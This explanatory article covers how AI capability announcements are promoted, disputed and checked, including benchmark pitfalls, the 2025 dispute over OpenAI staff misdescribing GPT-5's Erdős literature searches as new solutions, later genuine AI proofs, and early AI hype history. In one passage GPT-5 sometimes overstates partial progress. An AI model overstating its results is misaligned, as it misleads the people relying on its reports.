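# How AI Breakthrough Claims Are Promoted, Disputed and Checked

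## What does an AI capability announcement claim, and who takes part in judging it?

A capability announcement is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or has done, something notable. Companies and researchers make these statements in social media posts, press calls, papers and demonstrations, about anything from exam scores to mathematical proofs. Other people then repeat, dispute or try to test them. One short sentence, such as "our model now outperforms accountants", usually contains several claims, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

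### Basic terms

Most current announcements are about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as generating, translating or summarising text. The model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word.

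An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe the usual mechanism as a loop in which the model generates text and the surrounding software carries out any tool request in that text and stores the result, until a stopping condition is met. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. It acknowledges that no definition is widely accepted, so two companies that announce "agents" may be describing quite different products.

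A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A preprint is a research paper posted online before peer review. A system card is a document, sometimes long and technical, in which a company reports its own tests of a model it is releasing.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In *The State of Lean*, its creator, de Moura (2026), stresses that it has "a small trusted kernel", the part of the program that accepts or rejects a proof. If the kernel works correctly, a mathematician need not trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. However, the kernel cannot check whether the theorem as written in Lean means the same thing as the theorem in ordinary language.

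### The six components of a claim

A capability announcement has six parts: the system, the task, the test setup, the result, the comparison and the interpretation. Suppose a fictional company, Larkmoor, posts: "Larkmoor-3 outperforms professional accountants. It scored 84% on LedgerTest, where qualified accountants average 71%. AI can now do an accountant's job." The remaining details are in an appendix to the company's preprint.

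| Component | What it specifies | In the Larkmoor example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, its version and its configuration | An internal version of Larkmoor-3 |
| Task | What the system had to do | 200 multiple-choice questions from old licensing exams |
| Test setup | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget | Web search; 16 attempts per question, with the most frequent answer counting |
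| Result | What happened | 168 correct answers, or 84% |
| Comparison | The people or earlier systems used as a yardstick | 25 accountants, one attempt each, no reference books, 71% on average |
| Interpretation | What the announcer concludes | AI can do an accountant's job |

A dispute can concern any one row of this table, such as the system, while the others stand. If a subscriber runs the version of Larkmoor-3 that the company sells and gets 70%, her result is important information about the product, but Larkmoor's 84% may still be accurate for the internal version. The same problem arises with real releases. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is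 available only to a small number of trusted partners. A cybersecurity score for Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of what a Fable 5 customer can do, although the underlying model is the same.

An accountant might accept the score but object that the exam is unlike real work, because its questions supply every relevant fact, while clients lose receipts and only half remember their transactions. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) repeats a similar criticism of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers widely accepted as a test of visual object recognition. ImageNet's categories came from one hierarchy of words, so it covered a narrower range of objects than its reputation implied.

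The test setup can change a score substantially without anyone making an error. If Larkmoor-3 gets 73% with one attempt per question and 84% with sixteen, both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the higher one will expect too much from a single query. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the background conditions that identify a test: how the tester accessed the model, the model's settings, any auxiliary tools, and the inference budget (the amount of computation or number of queries allowed for producing answers). Without these details, nobody can tell whether two published scores are comparable.

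The result itself can also be questioned. Suppose a lecturer discovers that 40 of the 200 questions were on a public revision website before Larkmoor trained its model. This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the system answered all 40 correctly, it answered 128 of the remaining 160, or 80%. The original count of 168 (84%) is still correct, but it probably overstates how well the system would do on unfamiliar questions. Chance also affects the score. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200), or about 2.6 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 79% to 89%, so a rival's score of 86% on the same test would not prove that the rival is better.

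Larkmoor's claim that its system outperforms accountants has less support than the system's 84% score. The accountants had one attempt while the system had sixteen, and they worked without the books and software they use every day. If they scored 90% in a fairer trial, Larkmoor would have to drop the word "outperforms" but could still report the 84%. A comparison with an earlier AI system needs the same scrutiny, since a company can easily give its new model more attempts or better tools than it gave the old one.

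Interpretation causes the longest arguments, partly because a sound result can be badly interpreted. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, illustrate this with questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. "The system answers 15 of 20 questions correctly" is a measurement. "It demonstrates proficiency in competition-level algebra" interprets that measurement, and "the system exhibits human-level math reasoning skills" goes much further. The paper distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can observe directly (such as accuracy on problems from a given textbook), from a construct such as "mathematical reasoning", which a tester can only infer from indirect signs. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

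More questions of the same sort may not close that gap. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that success on a legal benchmark fits several descriptions equally well: general legal reasoning, answering legal questions when the text is supplied, or recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions predict the same results on every question in the test, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding current law and comparing sources. Only a different kind of test can therefore distinguish between them.

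Word choice can have the same effect without readers noticing. LaCroix and colleagues call it "glosslighting" when someone gives a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, benefits from the familiar meaning, and keeps the technical one to fall back on. One of their examples is an influential paper on "chain of thought", the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's text left open whether the network was actually "reasoning", but its title states that the technique "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that every speaker intends to mislead, and they accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history. Their examples of usage and philosophical analysis make the double meaning clear but do not show how many readers it misleads.

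A single verb can make a capability claim misleading. In October 2025, OpenAI staff presented answers that GPT-5 had found in existing papers as solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A result can be valid even if its interpretation goes too far. Salaudeen and colleagues argue, against critics of benchmarks, that Olympiad accuracy may be a poor measure of reasoning in general and still be decent evidence that a system can handle textbook linear algebra. Similarly, Larkmoor's 84% could be real even if AI cannot do an accountant's job, so reproducing the score would not show that accountants are replaceable.

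### What would settle the claim

Announcements also differ in what evidence could settle a dispute about them. A test score is the simplest case, because an outsider with access to the same system can run the same benchmark under the same setup and see whether they get the same score. Held-out questions, which testers keep from the developer so that the model cannot have trained on them, help show whether the score reflects more than memorization.

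The evidence for a solved mathematical problem is the proof, which a reader can check without access to the AI that produced it. A timeline kept by the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, shows how varied these announcements have become. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems. In September, Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to establish a stronger bound on gaps between prime numbers. Both September results could easily be reported as an AI proving a theorem, but only the prime-gap result was new mathematics. Anthropic had put into machine-checkable form a theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s.

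A laboratory discovery, such as a new drug candidate or material, needs an experiment to confirm it. If a model predicts that a molecule will bind to a protein, someone has to make the molecule and measure whether it does. A second laboratory may need months to repeat the work.

An AI's security abilities are hard to check because the evidence can be dangerous. If an AI finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maintainers can confirm it quickly, but publishing the details before they have repaired it would help attackers. Outsiders may therefore see only totals. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that new AI capabilities raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. That is more than eleven times as many as before. To judge the increase, a reader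 would want to know which software was involved, the period covered, the starting number and how serious the flaws were.

Claims that an AI system does useful work take longer to settle than claims about benchmark scores because the evidence has to come from the workplace. Reynolds separates four things that sales pitches tend to merge: a model's answers on a benchmark, the output of a product built on that model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences for the organisation that relies on it. Good evidence about one is not necessarily good evidence about the next. He cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false information presented as fact) because the tools looked up documents before answering. Researchers later evaluated such tools under a plan they had registered in advance, and found hallucinations on more than 17% of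 queries. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, find a similar habit in machine-learning research, where papers promise social benefits and typically support the promise only with performance figures.

The broadest labels have no agreed test. The best known is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines AGI in its glossary as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The definition does not specify which humans are the standard, which tasks count or how many exceptions "almost all" permits. Thais notes that the term has no agreed scientific definition. Two people can accept every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Another benchmark will not resolve the disagreement unless they first agree on what score would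 qualify.

Many announcements mix these types of claim. Larkmoor's post begins with a test score, which an outsider could check in an afternoon, and ends with a claim about useful work, which would require a trial in real accounting firms to check.

### Who takes part

Company staff start the process and know the most about it, since they hold the records of prompts and failed runs. Their employer also gains if the public believes the result. The researcher who ran a test and the executive who posts about it may describe it quite differently.

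Investors fund AI companies, and according to the Singapore Consensus, AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy. An investor who comments on a company's result may have a financial reason to praise it, such as owning part of the company, or to belittle it, such as having bet on its shares falling.

Commentators include newsletter writers, podcast hosts and academics with large online followings. Some test systems themselves, while others only pass on what they have read. Journalists bring announcements to a general audience, often on short deadlines. Thais observes that reporters may lack the background to describe a system accurately even when researchers explain it well, and that researchers do not always explain it well. Her example is a paper that called a Go-playing program "superhuman" and said it worked "without human knowledge", although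 people who understood the game had designed it.

Subject experts, such as mathematicians, biologists, lawyers or security engineers, can tell whether a task matters in their field and whether an answer is correct or already known. But they may not be experts in AI testing. For example, a mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how many failed attempts came before it.

Professional evaluators test AI systems, or examine other people's tests, as their main work. They work in government institutes, universities, non-profits and companies. For example, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research laboratory Simula published *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysis assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are but does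 not test the models, so it cannot confirm or refute any particular score. Consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Any of these people can do an independent check, which is a test of a claim by people who did not make it and do not depend on its being true. A job title does not make someone independent. An evaluator whose income depends on the developer's goodwill may be less independent than a hobbyist with a subscription.

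Anyone on this list can be a "booster" or a "critic". A booster promotes AI claims or reads them in their strongest form, whether or not money is involved, and a critic publicly disputes AI claims or the meaning given to them. The same person can be either, depending on the claim. For example, a mathematician may tell colleagues that an AI-written proof is correct and important, but also argue that it is no evidence of AGI.

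Both roles leave room for hype, which means presenting a result as stronger, newer or more general than its evidence supports. Kou and colleagues borrow the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts exaggerated accounts of what AI systems can do and warns of the harms of systems that work too well. Critics can also understate what AI can do. The claim "No AI can do an accountant's job" is as broad as Larkmoor's slogan, and anyone who makes it needs to give the same details: which systems, on which tasks, under what test setup and compared with whom.

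## What went wrong with OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Mathematicians had already published those solutions years or decades earlier. Weil's post drew a public correction within hours, and he soon deleted it. By the following January, an AI system had solved an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

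### Erdős problems and the word "open"

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started collecting them in early 2023 because he struggled to keep track of which had been solved. His website, erdosproblems.com, listed nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025. The problems vary greatly in difficulty. Some are among the best-known questions in their field, while others, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős*, were forgotten until the website made them popular.

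Bloom marks each problem as open or solved. "Open" means that he knows of no paper solving the problem. On the pages of open problems, he warns that the status reflects "the current belief of the owner of this website" and that papers he does not know of may already contain a solution. Such papers turned up regularly. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, he changed 111 problems from open to solved, some only because somebody had rediscovered or verified an old proof.

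### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

The episode began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem #339 looked too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a published solution. Howlett (2026) recounts in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI. Together they used the chatbot to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

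Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, described the first find accurately. In a post on X, he called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and joked that it had "solved" #339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". He dates the post to 11 October, while eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) dates it to the 12th. Sellke followed with the full tally of ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven others. "Listed as open" was correct, but readers needed to know Bloom's disclaimer to see how little it meant. "Significant partial progress" was already ambiguous, because that progress was also in published papers.

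On Friday 17 October Bubeck posted again, this time writing that solutions had been "found". The AI critic Gary Marcus says in *Erdosgate* that 100,000 people viewed this post. Weil went further, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that were "previously unsolved". He also credited it with progress on eleven more, and described all of them as "open for decades".

A person can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up. Bubeck's first post made clear that he meant looking it up, and his second left the reader to guess. Weil's words "previously unsolved" ruled that meaning out, since nobody can look up a solution that does not exist. His post was false, whatever he had intended by "found". The six components of a capability announcement show where the change happened:

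| Component | What had happened | What a reader could take from Weil's post |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-5 with internet access, prompted by two mathematicians | GPT-5 |
| Task | Search for published solutions | Solve the problems |
| Test setup | A link or screenshot, with an instruction to search despite the "open" label | No information |
| Result | References to ten solutions, and partial results on eleven more problems | Ten new solutions, and new progress on eleven more problems |
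| Comparison | What Bloom knew of the literature | What all mathematicians had managed in decades |
| Interpretation | AI is very good at searching mathematical literature | AI can solve problems that defeated mathematicians |

The numbers ten and eleven passed from post to post unchanged, so a reader who compared only the figures would have found nothing wrong.

### The challenge and the retreat

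Bloom replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had turned up existing papers with solutions he had not known about. He was well placed to judge, since the claim rested on a label he had written. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards." Both worked for OpenAI's competitors, and neither added evidence to Bloom's. An early report in The Decoder misquoted Bloom as writing "misinterpretation", a milder word that shifts some of the blame from the writer to the reader.

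Weil deleted his post. Bubeck deleted his the next day and said that readers had misunderstood him, which Marcus did not believe. Bubeck's post of 11 October partly supports both men. He had described the work correctly in public six days before the post he deleted, so he knew what GPT-5 had done when he chose the vaguer wording. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reported apologies from the OpenAI staff who had amplified the claim. In a long explanation published later, Bubeck acknowledged that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion" and that the moment called for "a more serious tone". In the lines Marcus quotes, Bubeck regrets the confusion and the joking but does not concede that he made a false claim.

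GPT-5 had supplied references to the papers where the answers came from, but OpenAI's staff presented the answers as new. Some critics then got the model's role wrong. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

### What GPT-5 had done

A fuller account appeared in November 2025 in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of reports led by OpenAI. Sawhney and Sellke wrote there that the references were generally accurate and easy to verify, and that they saw none that the model had invented, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. OpenAI had an interest in a favourable account, but anyone can look up the cited papers.

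These examples show why mathematicians valued the searches. Erdős and a co-author had posed #339 in a 100-page paper full of problems. About 700 later works cite that paper, any of which might have contained the answer, and GPT-5 Pro found the right one on the first attempt. The solution to #515 was in a 1984 paper that proves a more general theorem and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a search for the problem's own terms would probably have missed it. The solution to #1043 was a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For #750, one of the partial results, the model added an easy step of reasoning that connected the published theorem to Erdős's question. Marcus's summary, that GPT-5 had roughly "crawled the web", leaves out this reading of the mathematics.

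Bloom said the model's literature search was "useful and impressive enough" without being exaggerated. He and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, soon began posting failed searches on the website too. If several models cannot find a solution to a problem, it is more likely, though not certain, that none has been published.

Olson's criticism better fits another case in the same OpenAI collection. Two researchers asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory, and after several wrong arguments it gave them an elegant proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon, whose name did not appear in GPT-5's answers, had published the same proof almost three years earlier.

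### The first new solutions

At first, AI tools contributed to the website mainly by finding old papers, and according to Howlett they had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column between October 2025 and February 2026. Some attempts at new proofs also turned out to address problems that had already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a proof of #333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and urged others to search the literature first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that #397, for which an AI produced a solution in January, had already appeared as an exercise in China's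 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The first solution to survive such scrutiny was to #728. The problem is to find how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. The exclamation marks denote factorials, products such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts the events in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026 Barreto posted a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. The website's wording of the problem was vague, and the forum decided that Barreto had settled only one version, so it counted his proof as a partial result. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version the forum had agreed on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a complete Lean proof.

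Forum members then asked whether a human had supplied a key idea, and Barreto said no. A user called KoishiChan, who had a record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one here and found none. Tao called the result a milestone, but he qualified this by saying that the AI had worked "more or less autonomously" and that similar methods had already produced similar results. Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work came closest, confirmed that he could prove a similar theorem by modifying his own argument. The proof was new, but an expert who tried the problem might well have found it.

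Companies also tried many of the listed problems at once. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that the website labelled open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight old ones that the team found in the literature; Quanta Magazine gives four and nine. By either count, most of the successes were again existing solutions. In May DeepMind announced that it had solved nine more problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine Lean statements covered parts or variants of only seven problems, and that the proofs unambiguously resolved four of them.

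### The unit distance conjecture

AI systems had so far solved mostly obscure Erdős problems, and some people concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial. To correct them, Bloom published a list of ten important ones on 16 April 2026. Five weeks later OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled one of the ten.

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in a large grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance was 1. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65 but only four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 neighbours one unit away. With the best choice of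 distance, this method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

The model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, for a fixed δ greater than zero and arbitrarily large n. Erdős's grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces them with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. It treats each one as a grid in many dimensions, selects a bounded region and projects the points in that region onto the plane. A simplified version of the proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, raised it to about 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

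Outside mathematicians checked this proof before OpenAI announced it. *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (Gasarch, 2026) reports that Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and that Sellke and Sawhney, also at OpenAI, verified the output. They had started the October episode. They then asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company also privately contacted Sawin, Tim Gowers and others. When OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May, it linked to the proof and to a companion paper by nine outsiders, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Bloom, who had exposed the October claim, vouched for this one alongside Alon,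 Gowers, Litt, Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood.

The nine did not all check the proof to the same depth. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background for a detailed assessment, although he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". The group also published its own complete proof, which is simpler than the model's and only a few pages long. Any specialist can follow it without trusting OpenAI or the nine.

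The checkers had less evidence about how the model had reached its result. According to Scientific American, no outside expert saw its original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Gasarch, Marcus argued that the proof was "AI-assisted". Gasarch thought there might be a continuum, but he trusted the nine and called it "AI-generated". Wood cautioned that the success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also objected that the model's paper did not credit closely related earlier work.

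Adamczewski and Bloom name two other famous Erdős problems, #146 and #183, that AI had solved by September 2026. They also gave five AI models 68 of the hardest problems still open, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none.

Weil's post was false when he wrote it, and later successes do not make it true. But an AI system solved a previously unsolved Erdős problem less than three months later, and a famous one, the unit distance problem, in May 2026. People who treated the October embarrassment as a guide to what AI would soon be able to do were also wrong. As late as February 2026, Howlett wrote in Scientific American that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math".

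## How were AI breakthroughs announced and disputed before ChatGPT?

Disputes like the one over the ten Erdős problems are almost as old as AI research. In 1958 a psychologist and the US Navy presented a learning machine to reporters, who wrote that it would one day be conscious. In the 1960s a leading scientist praised a computer for discovering a geometry proof that was already more than 1,600 years old.

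### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron. It was an early neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns by changing the strength of its connections. The Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented it with Rosenblatt at a press event in Washington in July 1958. Visionary Marketing's *Perceptron* (2024) quotes at length from the resulting New York Times report. A second Times report gave a score for one experiment.

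| | What Rosenblatt demonstrated | What the Times told readers to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A simulation on an IBM 704, a $2 million general-purpose computer | A purpose-built perceptron in about a year, for about $100,000 |
| Task | Tell whether a square was on the left or the right | Walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious; later, recognise people and translate speech |
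| Performance | 97 correct answers in 100 trials | No test and, for most of the abilities, no date |

Telling squares on the left from squares on the right suited the perceptron's design. The machine's light sensors feed a layer of randomly connected units. Units that are active when the machine gives a reinforced answer grow stronger, so they have more influence on that answer next time. Squares on each side set off different sensors, so the machine could separate them without recognising a square.

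Much of the exaggeration was Rosenblatt's own, though he later blamed the newspapers, which he compared in a 1962 book to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". An Oklahoma paper did announce a Frankenstein monster, but Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt himself as claiming it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. In a laboratory magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming "birth" of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The same article mentions automatic translators and robot passengers for spacecraft, so the Times did not invent those either.

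A careful reader could also find the evidence and its limits in the article. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units for each answer, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify 92% of familiar shapes and 85% of new ones. That version needed an experimenter to supply the right answers. Without one, it ended up giving the same answer to everything. For the version that would learn unaided, he had a mathematical theorem and a simulation still in progress. He warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future", but only after several pages of much bolder statements.

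Rosenblatt's best-known critics, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also had a stake in the dispute. They favoured a rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" in their work and a concern that perceptrons were drawing away research money. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* correctly proved that simple perceptrons cannot perform certain tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. But they were wrong to guess that networks with more layers would be a dead end. Multi-layer networks now recognise faces and translate speech, much as Rosenblatt had forecast.

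### Four predictions with a deadline

Most of the perceptron forecasts had no date, but Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first programs to prove theorems and play chess, gave theirs a deadline. Simon delivered their lecture at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He told the audience that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. The lecture was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

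| Prediction for November 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules forbid it | Missed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra that people had posed |
| Critics will accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | Unclear. Simon did not say which critics, or how many |
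| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about programs | Missed |

The chess prediction was the best of the four because anyone could check it, but it was off by thirty years. William Rapaport, a computer scientist, asked Simon about it in 1998. In their email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible as a judgement about where computing was heading, but Simon had predicted results within ten years.

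### Dreyfus and the chess program

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the first prominent attack on such claims. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's brother worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that supported Newell and Simon's work, and this connection led RAND to hire Dreyfus to evaluate that work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

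In his best pages, Dreyfus checked what others had claimed. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had written that a program by Herbert Gelernter had found a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years" had missed. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about 300 AD. As with GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, the program had produced a correct answer and a person had wrongly called it new. Dreyfus also found a forecast by Gelernter whose deadline had passed. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

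Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 1960, and concluded, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He thought such programs failed because they lacked abilities that digital computers could not have. For example, a chess player senses which part of the board matters without examining every move, while a program has to search. He therefore thought progress in the harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", more like the brain.

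In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) emphasized the defeat. Dreyfus could reply that he had described the programs of 1965, and that he was a poor player. His later book, *What Computers Can't Do*, calls him a "rank amateur", according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017). The game was still a fair test of whether a program could play amateur chess.

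Papert separated three claims in Dreyfus's work: that computers have some limit in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that programs were already close to that limit. The chess game was evidence against stagnation and a nearby limit, but had no bearing on whether some limit exists. Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the 1950s, without considering what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

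Later results have supported that objection. *Alchemy and AI* (Wollowski, 2024), a lecture, reports that neural networks outperform people in three of Dreyfus's four areas, all except problem solving. Two years later an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture. Dreyfus was right that Simon would miss his deadline, but he underestimated how far the machines could go. He had said that digital computers would not be enough, and neural networks run on them. His admirers can still say that he was right about the rule-based programs of his day, and that neural networks resemble the brain more closely.

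### Lighthill's report and McDermott's complaint

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, but *Intelligence is not Artificial*, an online timeline of AI, lists the quotation without the denial.

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outside assessment of AI. In his 1973 report, he accepted the value of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he was much harsher about work meant to connect the two, particularly general-purpose robots. His main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows too quickly, a problem called the "combinatorial explosion." A program with ten options at each step faces 100 sequences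 after two steps and ten billion after ten. Lighthill argued that methods that solved small demonstration problems would therefore fail on realistic ones unless the program had knowledge to narrow the search. AI researchers disputed his conclusions in responses printed with the report and in a televised debate.

The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The timeline's claim that Lighthill "kills A.I. in Britain" is therefore too strong. The government resumed substantial funding in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which ministers set up largely because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The Japanese project also fell short of its grander aims, so British funding had recovered partly because of inflated expectations.

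In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may persuade readers, and himself, that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. He thought the name of Newell and Simon's puzzle-solving program, General Problem Solver, had by itself caused needless excitement.

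The field's name has a similar history. LaCroix and colleagues note that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract funding for a summer workshop. They also describe a current example of the kind McDermott criticised, a software setting called "enable_thinking" that makes a language model write more text before its conclusion. Renaming the setting would not change the answers, so the name is not evidence of what the model is doing or whether it can reason.

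### Moving the goalposts

AI researchers complain that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each success by saying it was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet.

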